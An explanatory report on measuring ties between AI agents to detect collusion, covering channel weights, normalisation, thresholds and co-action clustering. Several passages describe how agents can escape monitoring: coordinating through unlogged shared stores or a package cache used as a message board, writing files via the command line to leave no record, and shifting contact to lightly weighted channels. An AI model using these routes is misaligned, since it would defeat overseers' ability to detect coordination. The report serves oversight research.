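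Agents can also discuss a problem at length without coordinating successfully. When eight agents each handled one step of a calculation, all ten runs failed because the agents never settled whether to round at every step or only at the end, though they discussed it in every run. Teams of four sent fewer messages and succeeded nine times out of ten, because one agent handled both of the steps affected by the rounding question.

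Naming a coordinator did not make that agent a centre of communication, so an analyst may not be able to check ties against the operator's plan for the team. In the eight-agent teams, almost no channel carried a disproportionate share of an agent's messages, with or without a coordinator.

The file record showed some links that nobody had planned. In 129 runs, agents opened another agent's private prompt, and in 52 they read the shared message log. An agent can learn what another knows this way without sending it anything, so a message count shows no contact. Destefanis and Aste could count these cases because the agents used the ordinary file tools. In ten runs, agents created the finished program through the command line, which left no record of the write. The gap was small, and these agents had no apparent reason to hide, but agents that wanted to avoid the record could use the command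 line for everything.

The researchers also collected two sets of runs without a coordinator, using identical prompts and the same model. On the chained task, the growth rates nearly matched, at 1.92 and 1.93. On the distributed task, they were 1.76 and 2.44, and one configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one set and 2.0 in the other. A burst of messages between two agents in a single run may therefore be ordinary variation. An analyst needs many runs of the same configuration to know what is normal. The range found here comes from only two artificial tasks and one model.

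### Comments that follow a schedule

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the commenting on Moltbook to the platform's instructions, so a comment there may not be evidence of a relationship between the commenter and the author. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at set intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a list of steps from Moltbook and follows it. The list included commenting, but upvoting was never an explicit step. Of the 6.7 million comments in the data, 97.3% received no upvotes.

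These comments were rarely part of a conversation. Only 3.3% of the links from one agent to another were reciprocated, compared with 22% or more in the studies of human platforms that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. An automatic classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that 85.9% of first contacts occurred when an agent commented on a new post with few upvotes. These agents were mostly responding to whatever was in the feed, regardless of who wrote it.

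Changes to the platform's rules also changed the counts. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell from 32.91 to 3.96. An analyst who compared ties before and after the change would see far less contact among newcomers, with no change in how they regarded one another. Both studies also relied on public data, so neither could include the 4,060 private conversations between agents that Neowin reported.

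### Which agents count as one actor

A phone number usually belongs to one person, but an AI agent can appear in a log under several identities. The model is the trained system that produces the text, and thousands of agents may share it. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and history. An account is the name an agent uses on a platform, and the operator is the person or company responsible for the agent. Any of these can serve as a node in the network, and the ties between nodes depend on which one is used.

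Suppose instances A and B share an account, while C runs on someone else's. A and B exchange 50 messages, and each sends ten to C. With instances as nodes, the strongest tie is between A and B. With accounts as nodes, A and B become a single node that sent C 20 messages, and the 50 messages between them disappear from the network. If all three run on the same model and the analyst uses models as nodes, no ties remain.

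Recording one actor under several identifiers can also hide a tie. If C restarts every day under a new identifier and receives one message a day for 20 days, the log shows 20 contacts with one message each, and none would meet Destefanis and Aste's minimum of two messages.

### People behind Moltbook accounts

Li described four accounts that probably needed to be merged. They wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those in the first part of the data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, but acknowledged that their unusually varied comments might point to several operators. If Li's conclusion is right, one person's script produced what looks like close coordination among four agents. Another 174,282 comments had no author's name, so an analyst couldn't assign them to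 any account.

Li also tried to distinguish agents that ran by themselves from agents that people prompted by hand. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while human prompts should make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The coefficient is closely related to the burstiness measure used for phone calls, and a coefficient of 1 corresponds to a burstiness of zero, the value expected from random timing. Li's human-influenced group therefore contains all the accounts whose posts were more clustered than random timing would make them.

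Automation can produce the same clusters. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study and found that 99 had irregular timing. They attributed this to scripts that act in rapid bursts and then pause. They counted comments as well as posts, while Li used only posts. Even so, irregular timing alone can't show whether a person was involved.

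Moltbook also changed its schedule during Li's study, from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for five days on each schedule would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 of half an hour, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.24. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, although it is fully automatic.

Li had no accounts whose status was known, and relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown to check the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li reports that every agent needed its owner to restore access, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention but doesn't establish that the owner prompted the posts.

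Even an agent that posts by itself acts on its owner's choices. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People posing as agents may also write some posts. According to Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post (Fortune, 2026). A tie between two accounts may therefore be a tie between two people.

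Researchers don't agree on how many owners there are. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 owners' handles on the social network X, nearly all linked to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The two counts cover different groups because linking an agent to a human operator is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), and Zerhoudi and colleagues could count only agents with a linked handle. One person can also have several handles. Their data therefore can't rule out bot farms, and merging accounts by handle would change almost none of the ties on the platform, even if many accounts had the same owner.

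### Identifiers and activity logs

Better identifiers would help, but an overseer may have only part of the record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish deployments that one organisation governs, deployments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single operator can label and log every agent only when one organisation governs the deployment.

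*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to link an agent's actions to the account that pays for its model. Someone affected by an agent sees its actions but not the account. The company that hosts the model sees the account and the text going in and out, but not what the agent does elsewhere. An authorised investigator places a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, and the company then searches its logs for that phrase within a short period. If an operator might filter out such codes, the investigator instead uses features of the content that the agent needs for its task. The same search could show that two apparently independent agents use one paying account, though it doesn't work for agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

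Other proposals attach an identifier from the start. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an identifier for each instance of an agent, which could also link the instance to any sub-agents it creates. The paper notes that existing access tokens, which let software use an online service, can't connect an agent's activity across the parties it deals with. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes including a permanent identifier in every log entry, tied to the model version and the agent's configuration. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes cryptographically binding an agent's identity to people's existing identifiers.

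The most useful log for estimating ties would record the instance, account, model and operator separately for each event. An analyst can later merge instances that share an account, but can't separate them if the log recorded only the account. No common standard for this exists yet. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that such systems were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The choice matters for tie strength because identities that last for one task would split the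 record of a long relationship between two agents into many short ones.

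## How the choice of channel weights changes the answer

Two analysts who weight the channels differently can compute tie scores from the same log and name different pairs of agents as the closest. The weights made little difference in the Facebook study by Jones and colleagues, where people who used one channel with a friend tended to use the others too. But in a deployment where some agents pass their work through files and hardly write to each other, while others do the reverse, the weights can determine which pair an overseer investigates.

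### Three pairs of agents

Consider three pairs of agents, P, Q and R. The log lists their messages and their shared-file exchanges, meaning the times one agent read a file that the other had written. An analyst divides each channel by its largest value, so that both have a maximum of 1, and gives messages a weight of w and files a weight of 1 − w:

score = w × (messages / 40) + (1 − w) × (file exchanges / 12)

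| Pair | Messages | File exchanges | Score | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 2 | 0.167 + 0.833w | 0.42 | 0.58 | **0.75** |
| Q | 10 | 12 | 1 − 0.75w | **0.78** | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| R | 28 | 8 | 0.667 + 0.033w | 0.68 | **0.68** | 0.69 |

As w rises, P's score goes up, Q's goes down and R's barely changes. Q and R tie when w is 0.333/0.783, or about 0.43, and R and P tie when w is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Q therefore ranks first for w below about 0.43, R between 0.43 and 0.625, and P above 0.625. The log contains no evidence for preferring one value of w over another, so which of the three is the main suspect depends only on the weight chosen.

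The meaning of a 0.5 weight depends on the numbers 40 and 12, even though the weight sounds neutral. It is clearer to ask how many messages count as much as one file exchange. P ranks first if the answer is fewer than 2, R if it is between 2 and 4.5, and Q if it is more than 4.5. People who know the deployment can at least argue about that number. A file may be worth dozens of messages if it contains half of the finished program, or none if it contains routine settings.

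### Rankings that hold under any weights

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If pair A has the value a_c on channel c and pair B has b_c, the difference between their scores is

s(A) − s(B) = Σ_c w_c × (a_c − b_c)

Pair A dominates pair B if A is at least as high as B on every channel. With non-negative weights, A then never scores below B, because no channel contributes a negative amount to A's score minus B's. If B is higher on even one channel, an analyst can make B win by putting all the weight on that channel. Taking logarithms or dividing by a maximum doesn't affect dominance, because neither changes the order of the pairs within a channel.

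None of P, Q and R dominates another. A fourth pair with eight messages and one file exchange would rank below all three under any weights, so dominance can rule out a pair even when it doesn't identify a suspect. Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the number of channels grows. If k channels are unrelated, the chance that one of two pairs dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 50% for two channels and about 3% for six.

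A pair may never come first under any weighting, even if no other pair dominates it. If R had made five file exchanges instead of eight, P would rank above it whenever an exchange was worth fewer than 4 messages, and Q would rank above it whenever an exchange was worth more than about 2.6. Every possible weighting falls in at least one of these ranges, so R would never come first. Weighted sums tend to rank pairs with very heavy contact on one channel above pairs with moderate contact on several.

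### Units and normalisation

Without normalisation, one message counts as much as one file exchange, and P scores 42, R 36 and Q 22. Dividing each channel's counts by that channel's maximum and weighting the channels equally makes one exchange worth 40/12, or about 3.3, messages, which moves R into first place. Normalisation is therefore a choice of weights, even if the analyst thinks of it only as data cleaning.

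Economists and statisticians know this problem from composite indicators, such as university league tables, which combine several measures into one score. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared two common ways to put measures on the same scale:

- **Min-max normalisation** subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so every measure runs from 0 to 1. The measures can still vary by very different amounts within that range.
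- **Standardisation** subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so every measure varies equally. It may work badly when a few values are far larger than the rest.

For P, Q and R, both methods happen to give one file exchange the same weight as three messages, and R stays first. The methods can give different results on other data.

Paruolo and colleagues also showed that equal weights don't give equal influence. In their example, a university dean gives the same weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 7/9, or 78%, of the variation in the total. Teaching and administration account for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, but the three shares must add up to 1.) Likewise, a channel on which all pairs score nearly the same can have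 almost no effect on a ranking of ties, even if its weight is large.

Tokens could serve as a common unit for agents' messages and files, since both consist of text, but runtimes may not record the tokens for each action. Destefanis and Aste had to estimate a message's tokens from its length, at about four characters per token. For files, they divided the tokens an agent produced in each turn equally among the tools it used in that turn. They warned that the two figures are not comparable and used them only to show the direction of a change.

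An analyst can also normalise for each actor instead of each channel. Mattie and colleagues divided a pair's call time by each person's total call time, then averaged the two shares to get a single number per tie. If A and B talk for 30 minutes, and A's total is 600 minutes while B's is 40, the shares are 0.05 and 0.75 and the average is 0.40. This stops talkative people from having only strong ties, but it exaggerates the ties of quiet ones. For example, an agent that sends only one message in a run has sent 100% of its messages to one recipient.

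The way a study normalizes tie strength can also affect its conclusions. Mattie and colleagues found weaker ties between people who spent more total time on the phone, and saw this as support for Elizabeth Bott's hypothesis that close-knit separate circles draw two people apart. However, they had calculated tie strength by dividing by total phone time, so part of this relation follows from the arithmetic.

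### Very large counts

Communication counts usually have a heavy tail, meaning most pairs have little contact and a few have an enormous amount. *Universal patterns in egocentric communication networks* (Iñiguez, Heydari and colleagues, 2023) found similarly uneven tie strengths across modes of communication in records of millions of people. It attributed the unevenness to a mixture of random choice and cumulative advantage, in which people contact those they have already contacted often. Software can produce even larger counts, for example when one agent sends another a status update every few seconds.

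One such pair can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a fourth pair, S, exchanges 200 status messages and no files. The analyst now divides message counts by 200 instead of 40. With equal weights, R's score drops from 0.68 to 0.40, while Q's drops only from 0.63 to 0.53. Q replaces R in first place and S comes second at 0.50, although P, Q and R communicate exactly as before. If the analyst adds raw counts instead, S comes first.

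Taking the logarithm of each count plus one before dividing by the maximum reduces this effect, and R then ranks first with or without S. Another remedy is winsorising, which replaces an extreme value with the next highest one. In the example, it would reduce S's 200 messages to 40 and restore the original scores of P, Q and R. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises plotting a measure and considering treatment for outliers if its skewness (how lopsided it is) is above 2 or below −2 and its kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) is above 3.5, or if its kurtosis alone is above 10.

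That advice suits country rankings better than a search for collusion, because colluding agents may be the outliers. An analyst who winsorises should keep a list of the trimmed pairs and examine them separately.

A large count may also include events that aren't contact between teammates. In one set of runs by Destefanis and Aste, teams of eight agents averaged 38.8 file reads, but only about 15 were of files in the team's own workspace. Most of the rest were of the reference solution, the hidden tests or files from other runs. Counting every read as sharing would have given file reads more than twice the weight of the workspace reads alone.

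### Two channels that record the same behaviour

Some systems send an automatic message whenever an agent writes a file. Each file exchange then counts twice, once at the file weight and once at the message weight, so files get a larger weight than the analyst intended.

Paruolo and colleagues worked out how much difference this can make. They returned to the dean's three measures, now with equal variances and equal weights, but with a correlation ρ between teaching and administration. The squared correlation of each measure with the total is

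- publications: 1 / (3 + 2ρ)
- teaching, and also administration: (1 + ρ)² / (3 + 2ρ)

When ρ is 0.7, publications have an influence of 0.23 and teaching has 0.66, almost three times as much, although the formula gives them the same weight.

Lowering the weights of the correlated measures doesn't always solve the problem. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights would have given the measures the importance the developers had announced. An analyst may have to merge or drop channels instead.

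An analyst can't tell from correlation alone which channels to merge. Messages and file exchanges may rise together because one automatically triggers the other, or because agents that work closely use both. Counting both channels in the first case counts the same interaction twice, but in the second case the agreement between them is evidence of a tie. The analyst has to know how the system generates its log entries to tell the two cases apart.

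### Channels missing from the log

A channel that nobody records has a weight of zero, even if the analyst didn't intend it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, showed that agents can coordinate entirely through such a channel. They ran groups of four agents that could not send messages. All four shared a store for saving intermediate results, but each agent's prompt presented the store as part of its own workspace. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation and needed the other's result, but no prompt mentioned other agents.

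In one series, two agents with a shared store both gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store instead, they never succeeded. A message log would have been empty in every run, so any score based on messages would have rated these pairs the same as unrelated agents.

Small changes in instructions can determine whether agents use a shared store as a channel. Agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs when their prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting, but in only one of 50 runs without that instruction. An operator who has seen no traffic through a shared store therefore can't assume that it will stay unused when the prompt changes.

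Recording the shared store can also make agents appear to cooperate when they don't. In one run, two agents with unrelated problems both saved a result under the name "eighth_term". One read the other's number, noticed that it was wrong for its own problem and ignored it. In the log, this looks the same as real cooperation. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend logging any state that agents share, and giving each agent its own set of names to prevent such collisions.

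They also describe an incident from July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated test environments discovered one another through a shared cache of software packages. The agents turned part of the cache into a message board, where investigators counted about 1,200 agents within a week. Nobody had designed the cache for communication, so it would probably not have been on a list of channels to weight.

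### Pairs and populations that use channels differently

Using one set of weights for every pair assumes that a message means the same for each of them. In *Contact activity and dynamics of the online elite*, Mones, Stopczynski and Lehmann (2016) tested how far channels agree among 532 students at the Technical University of Denmark. The students carried phones that recorded calls and used Bluetooth to detect other participants nearby. The researchers also had the students' Facebook interactions. They measured proximity at two distances, within about 10 to 15 metres and within one metre.

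| Channels compared | Correlation of tie strengths |
|---|---|
| Facebook and calls | 0.007 |
| Facebook and proximity within 10–15 m | 0.130 |
| Facebook and proximity within 1 m | 0.146 |
| Calls and proximity within 10–15 m | 0.510 |
| Calls and proximity within 1 m | 0.554 |

How often two students interacted on Facebook was practically unrelated to how often they phoned each other. An analyst who moved weight from calls to Facebook would therefore get a very different ranking of pairs by tie strength. Channels within a single platform, as in Jones and colleagues' data, were much more closely related.

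Proximity was by far the most common kind of contact. Of all possible pairs, 48% had been within ten metres of each other, mostly because they attended the same classes, but had no recorded call or Facebook contact. The 1,000 strongest ties based on proximity within one metre included only 58% of the pairs who called each other. A large weight on proximity would therefore rank many classmates above friends. Weighting both distances would make this worse, since two people within one metre are also within ten.

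The channel also affected who appeared central. Mones and colleagues compared the ten most central students in each network. Those who were central in calls or on Facebook met others more in the evenings and at weekends, while the meetings of those central in proximity followed the timetable. They concluded that the differences between channels make it hard to reduce a relationship to a single layer.

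The strongest ties may be the least sensitive to weights. *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* (2018) ranked people's contacts by calls and texts together. In one data set, the highest-ranked contacts typically received both, while lower-ranked contacts were more likely to receive only calls or only texts. This pattern is partly automatic, because using both channels raises a contact's total, but it means that weights matter most in the middle and lower ranks, where one pair might only call and another only text.

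Weights fitted to one population can also fail in another. *Categorizing and measuring social ties* (Nelimarkka and Karikoski, 2012) cites a Korean study in which students kept up their relationships through several media, while office workers used different media for different groups of people. Email might indicate a weak tie in one group and be the main channel between colleagues in the other. *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think* (Kqiku and Reinhardt, 2023) reports that participants exchanged more calls and text messages with friends and family than with colleagues and acquaintances, so weights fitted to friendships would be a poor guide to working relationships.

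For agents, changing the task can have the same effect as changing the population. In Destefanis and Aste's experiments, messages usually came before file writing in 86% of runs when teams pieced together a specification, but in only 12% to 14% when each agent wrote steps of a calculation. Weights fitted to the first task would underrate files on the second, even though the agents used the same model.

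### The cut-off between a tie and no tie

Many analyses need a network in which two actors either have a tie or don't, so the analyst must choose a minimum score for a tie. The effect of that minimum depends on the weights. With a minimum of 0.6 and equal weights, Q and R have ties and P doesn't. If w rises to 0.7, P gains a tie and Q loses one.

De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication*, studied the effect of the cut-off with emails among 19,817 people at a US university over two years. They defined the strength of a tie as the geometric mean of the emails sent each way per year:

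strength = √(emails from i to j × emails from j to i)

If tie strength is the geometric mean of the messages sent in each direction, two people who send each other four and nine emails a year have a tie of strength six. If only one of them ever writes, the strength is zero. This measure removes bulk mail, but on Moltbook, where agents rarely reciprocated, it would remove almost every tie. It would also give zero to an agent that reports regularly to another and never gets an answer.

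| Minimum strength | Average number of contacts | Average number of people within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 1,845 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 956 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 78 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Earlier researchers had used definitions close to 0.5, 5 and 15, all of which are defensible. News could reach almost 2,000 people in two steps under one of these definitions and 16 under another.

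De Choudhury and colleagues then tested which cut-off gave the most useful network by using each network to predict people's university status, gender, future email volume and school. Predictions were best at a cut-off of 5 to 10, and up to about 30% better than with every tie included. Dropping weak ties helped even when the model was also given the strength of the remaining ties. Emails from the energy company Enron gave similar results on the two tasks the researchers could repeat.

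The researchers cautioned that this agreement may have arisen because all the tasks depended on the same tendency of similar people to be in contact, and that the match between the two organisations may have been a coincidence. There is also no reason to expect the same cut-off to apply to agents as to people who write emails. The method for choosing a cut-off carries over better than the number itself. An analyst can choose the cut-off that best predicts something they can check, such as which agents behave differently after losing contact.

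The effect is just as strong in agents' logs. Destefanis and Aste counted how many teammates the average agent wrote to in teams of eight. On the specification task, the average agent wrote at least one message to nearly all seven teammates, but at least two messages to only about five in one collection of runs and three in another. On the calculation task, the two-message minimum gave about two teammates. Counting a single message as a tie can make a team with a clear structure look as if everyone is connected to everyone.

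*Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), a review of networks built from correlations between variables, advises against using a single threshold without checking how robust the results are. The same applies to tie scores, and an analyst can check this with little effort by repeating the analysis at several thresholds.

### Testing how much a ranking depends on the weights

With two channels, an analyst can work out the full ranking for every choice of weights, as for P, Q and R. R always ranks first or second, while P and Q each come last for some weights. An overseer with time to investigate two pairs should therefore include R whatever the weights.

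The share of the range is not a probability, because it depends on how the counts are scaled. After division by the maximum, Q ranks first over 43% of the range, R over 20% and P over 37%. With raw counts, the shares are 18% for Q, 15% for R and 67% for P. With more channels, the analyst can try a grid of weights. Six channels with weights in steps of 0.1 give 3,003 combinations, and a computer can work out the ranking for each of them in moments.

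In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend extending this idea to every decision in a study. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find reasonable alternatives, discard combinations that make no sense and repeat the analysis with each remaining combination. Linde and colleagues did this for a study that found that news outlets report more on China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, so the direction of the finding was robust, but in some the range of uncertainty included zero.

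For tie scores, the decisions would include the weights, normalisation, logarithms, the treatment of outliers and the cut-off. The number of combinations grows quickly, and Linde and colleagues accept that many researchers can test only the most important ones. They also point out that the choice of which ones are important can affect the result. The combinations can include only channels that were logged.

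The simplest test is to drop one channel at a time and see whether the ranking changes. Dropping files puts P first, and dropping messages puts Q first. R ranks first only when both channels count, so the test makes it look the least secure of the three, even though it is the only one that never ranks last. The test can also make a ranking look more robust than it is. If two channels record the same behaviour, dropping only one barely changes the ranking because the other still counts, so the analyst should drop them together.

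An analyst who suspects pair P can always find weights that put P first. Fixing the weights before looking at the results prevents this, but the weights may still be wrong, and Linde and colleagues object that this tests only one combination. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which combinations to run. An overseer could commit to a range of weights and a rule for acting on the results, such as investigating any pair that ranks in the top two throughout the range.

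Channel weights can be learned from labelled cases, so that they rest on evidence rather than the analyst's opinion. Researchers fitted the models of human tie strength this way. Doing the same for collusion would require a set of known colluders. Researchers planted most of the available cases in experiments, so the weights would reflect how those researchers told the agents to behave. Real cases are rare, and many different weightings would fit a few cases equally well.

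Without labels, an analyst might fit the weights to the shape of the network, but this can give contradictory answers. *ESPRESSO* (Oettershagen and Sarpe, 2026) estimates tie strength from the links alone, on the principle that if one person has strong ties to two others, those two should also be connected. It compares these estimates with the volume of communication in two data sets. The rank correlation was 0.28 for emails within a European institution but negative for private messages between university students, so the pairs of students who wrote most tended to have weaker ties by this measure. An analyst who fitted weights to this measure would therefore give emails a positive weight in the first data set and messages a negative weight in the second. Oettershagen and Sarpe stress that message volume isn't ground truth either, and that the two quantities measure different things.

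An analyst can avoid weights by ranking the pairs separately on each channel and looking at the top of each ranking. This shows that P's contact consists of messages and Q's of files, which a sum would hide. But an analyst who looks only at first places will miss R, which is second on both channels. False alarms also add up across channels. If each of six independent channels flags 5% of innocent pairs, then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of innocent pairs get at least one flag. Researchers can also treat the channels as layers of one multiplex network, but they have to choose weights again if they later merge the layers.

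### Activity that moves to another channel

If the channel weights are fixed, agents that want to appear unconnected can lower their tie-strength score by moving their contact to a lightly weighted channel, while communicating and coordinating as much as before. Operators who want their agents to look independent can have them do the same.

A similar shift can happen for innocent reasons, so the shift itself isn't evidence of evasion. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through files, direct messages on the specification task fell from about 10,500 tokens per run to 1,700. In later runs without access to the test files, the number of messages fell from 134 to 26.

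An overseer can limit the problem by giving every recorded channel some minimum weight. This makes it harder for contact to disappear from the score, but it also counts more trivial contact, which raises the number of false alarms. Another option is to compare each channel with its own past and look for a fall in one that coincides with a rise in another. That requires knowing how much the channels normally vary. Both messaging and file use differed between Destefanis and Aste's two matching collections of runs. In one configuration, teams used an average of 18.0 different files per run in one collection and 4.3 in the other.

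Keeping the weights secret makes them harder to exploit but prevents outsiders from checking the score. Regularly learning new weights from recent cases may not help much, because those cases come from groups the overseer has caught. A channel used only by groups that escaped detection would keep its low weight.

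## Finding coordinated groups from joint actions

A tie-strength score starts from contact between two actors. Researchers who look for coordinated accounts on social media usually start from co-actions, in which two accounts do the same thing to the same object, such as reposting the same message. They use co-actions because the people behind the accounts can plan in private, but outsiders can see the public result, such as forty accounts sharing the same link within an hour. Two accounts can therefore have a strong link even if they have never exchanged a message.

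The general form of the method comes from *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* by Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021). They applied it to five influence campaigns on Twitter, on subjects including US elections, the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war. Depending on the campaign, they compared accounts by their identities, images, hashtag sequences, retweets or posting times.

Many researchers have since built on this idea. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) reviewed 125 studies of coordination on social media. They divide coordination into actors, actions and intent, and note that most detection methods rely on actions, which are usually visible, while intent is not. They also found that researchers tend to define coordination by what their technique measures. Some definitions require similar behaviour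 and others require close timing, while Pacheco and colleagues looked for a "surprising lack of independence". Researchers in these studies usually call a group coordinated when it scores above a cut-off.

Detecting a coordinated group is also separate from judging whether its behaviour is acceptable. In June 2020, many teenagers coordinated on TikTok to reserve large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, and then stayed away. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against such a campaign, because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users.

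### From a list of actions to a group of accounts

*Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) used the method on two Twitter datasets. One contains 11.3 million tweets about the December 2019 UK general election, from 1.18 million accounts. The other contains 3,293 accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian state-backed operation, and 31,303 control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days. The study covered five co-actions: retweeting the same post, replying to the same post, mentioning the same user, using the same hashtag and sharing the same link.

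**Choosing accounts.** The 1.18 million accounts in the election data form about 700 billion pairs, too many to compare. Mannocci and colleagues kept only the most active 5% of accounts for each of the five kinds of action. All other accounts get a weight of zero, so a campaign spread over thousands of quiet accounts could go undetected. The Russian dataset was small enough to keep every account.

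**Listing each account's actions.** The analyst lists the items each account acted on, with a count for each, and first removes items that would link almost everyone. For the election data, these included the hashtags used to collect the tweets and mentions of the main parties and their leaders. The researchers also reduced each link to its web domain and left out common domains such as youtube.com. This is reasonable for an election, but accounts coordinating to promote one YouTube video would show no link on this channel.

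**Giving popular items less weight.** Two accounts that share an obscure post are more likely to be connected than two accounts that share a post seen by millions. To account for this, researchers use a formula from text search called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight of an item = n × ln(N / d)

Here n is the number of times the account acted on the item, N is the number of accounts, and d is the number of accounts that acted on the item. If 500 of 1,000 accounts retweeted a post, it gets a weight of ln(2), or 0.69, for each account that retweeted it once. If only five retweeted it, the weight is ln(200), or 5.30.

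TF-IDF weighting works less well in small groups. Suppose four agents in a team of five collude through one file that the fifth never opens. The file's weight is ln(5/4), or 0.22, while a file used by only two agents gets ln(5/2), or 0.92. If all five use a file, its weight is zero. Because TF-IDF gives little weight to whatever most agents do, it can hide a group that makes up most of the deployment.

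**Computing similarity.** The analyst then compares two accounts' weighted lists with cosine similarity:

similarity(i, j) = Σ_k (x_ik × x_jk) / (√(Σ_k x_ik²) × √(Σ_k x_jk²))

In this formula, x_ik is the weight of item k for account i. The similarity is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if their weights are proportional. Suppose two accounts each retweeted one of the popular posts above and one obscure post. With TF-IDF, their similarity is 0.02 if they share only the popular post and 0.98 if they share only the obscure one. Without TF-IDF, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

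Cosine similarity also ignores how active the accounts were. Two accounts that each retweeted a single post have a similarity of 1 if it was the same post. Two accounts that each retweeted 100 equally weighted posts, with 80 in common, have a similarity of 0.8, although 80 matches are much better evidence of a connection than one.

**Dividing time into windows.** Coordinated accounts often act close together in time, so analysts usually compare accounts within short periods. Pacheco and colleagues grouped posting times into 30-minute intervals. Mannocci and colleagues used six-hour windows for the election data, with a new window starting every five hours. Any two actions less than an hour apart then share a window, but whether actions further apart do can depend on when they fall. If the first window starts at midnight, actions at 00:05 and 05:55 count as simultaneous, while actions at 04:50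 and 06:20 don't, even though they are closer together. Mannocci and colleagues used seven-day windows for the Russian data, which cover nine years.

The analyst then has to combine each pair's similarities across windows, and the method determines whether one close match counts for more than a long series of weaker ones. Suppose one pair has a similarity of 0.9 in a single window and another has 0.3 in each of ten. Averaging over the windows in which a pair appears ranks the first pair higher, by 0.9 to 0.3, while adding ranks the second higher, by 3.0 to 0.9. Mannocci and colleagues describe a mixture of averaging and adding.

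**Removing weak links.** Even moderately active accounts produce a huge number of links. In the election data, shared mentions alone produced 1.15 billion. The researchers first removed pairs with too few shared actions, choosing a minimum for each channel that left at most 20,000 accounts. They then removed links whose similarity was below the channel's median.

| Co-action in the election data | Minimum number of shared actions | Average similarity of remaining links |
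|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the same user | 48 | 0.17 |
| Retweeting the same post | 26 | 0.19 |
| Using the same hashtag | 14 | 0.36 |
| Replying to the same post | 4 | 0.61 |
| Sharing the same web domain | 3 | 0.92 |

At this stage, the minimum of three shared domains counted as much as the minimum of 48 shared mentions, so one domain counted as much as 16 mentions. These minimums act as channel weights, although the researchers chose them to keep the computation manageable and the channels similar in size, not to judge evidence.

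A median cut-off always keeps about half the links, even if none of the accounts are coordinated. Keeping a fixed share of the strongest links, such as the top 0.5% that Pacheco and colleagues kept, also always leaves some links. An analyst needs a null model to test whether the remaining links are stronger than chance would produce. Mannocci and colleagues conclude in their survey that the field still has no well-defined null models.

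**Finding groups.** The last step looks for communities, which are sets of accounts with more or stronger links to each other than to the rest. The most common tool is the Louvain algorithm, which moves accounts between communities as long as this raises a quantity called modularity:

Q = (1 / 2W) × Σ_ij [A_ij − γ × s_i × s_j / (2W)] × δ(c_i, c_j)

A_ij is the weight of the link between accounts i and j, s_i is the total weight of i's links, and W is the total weight in the network. The factor δ is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Modularity compares the weight inside communities with the weight expected if the same total were spread at random.

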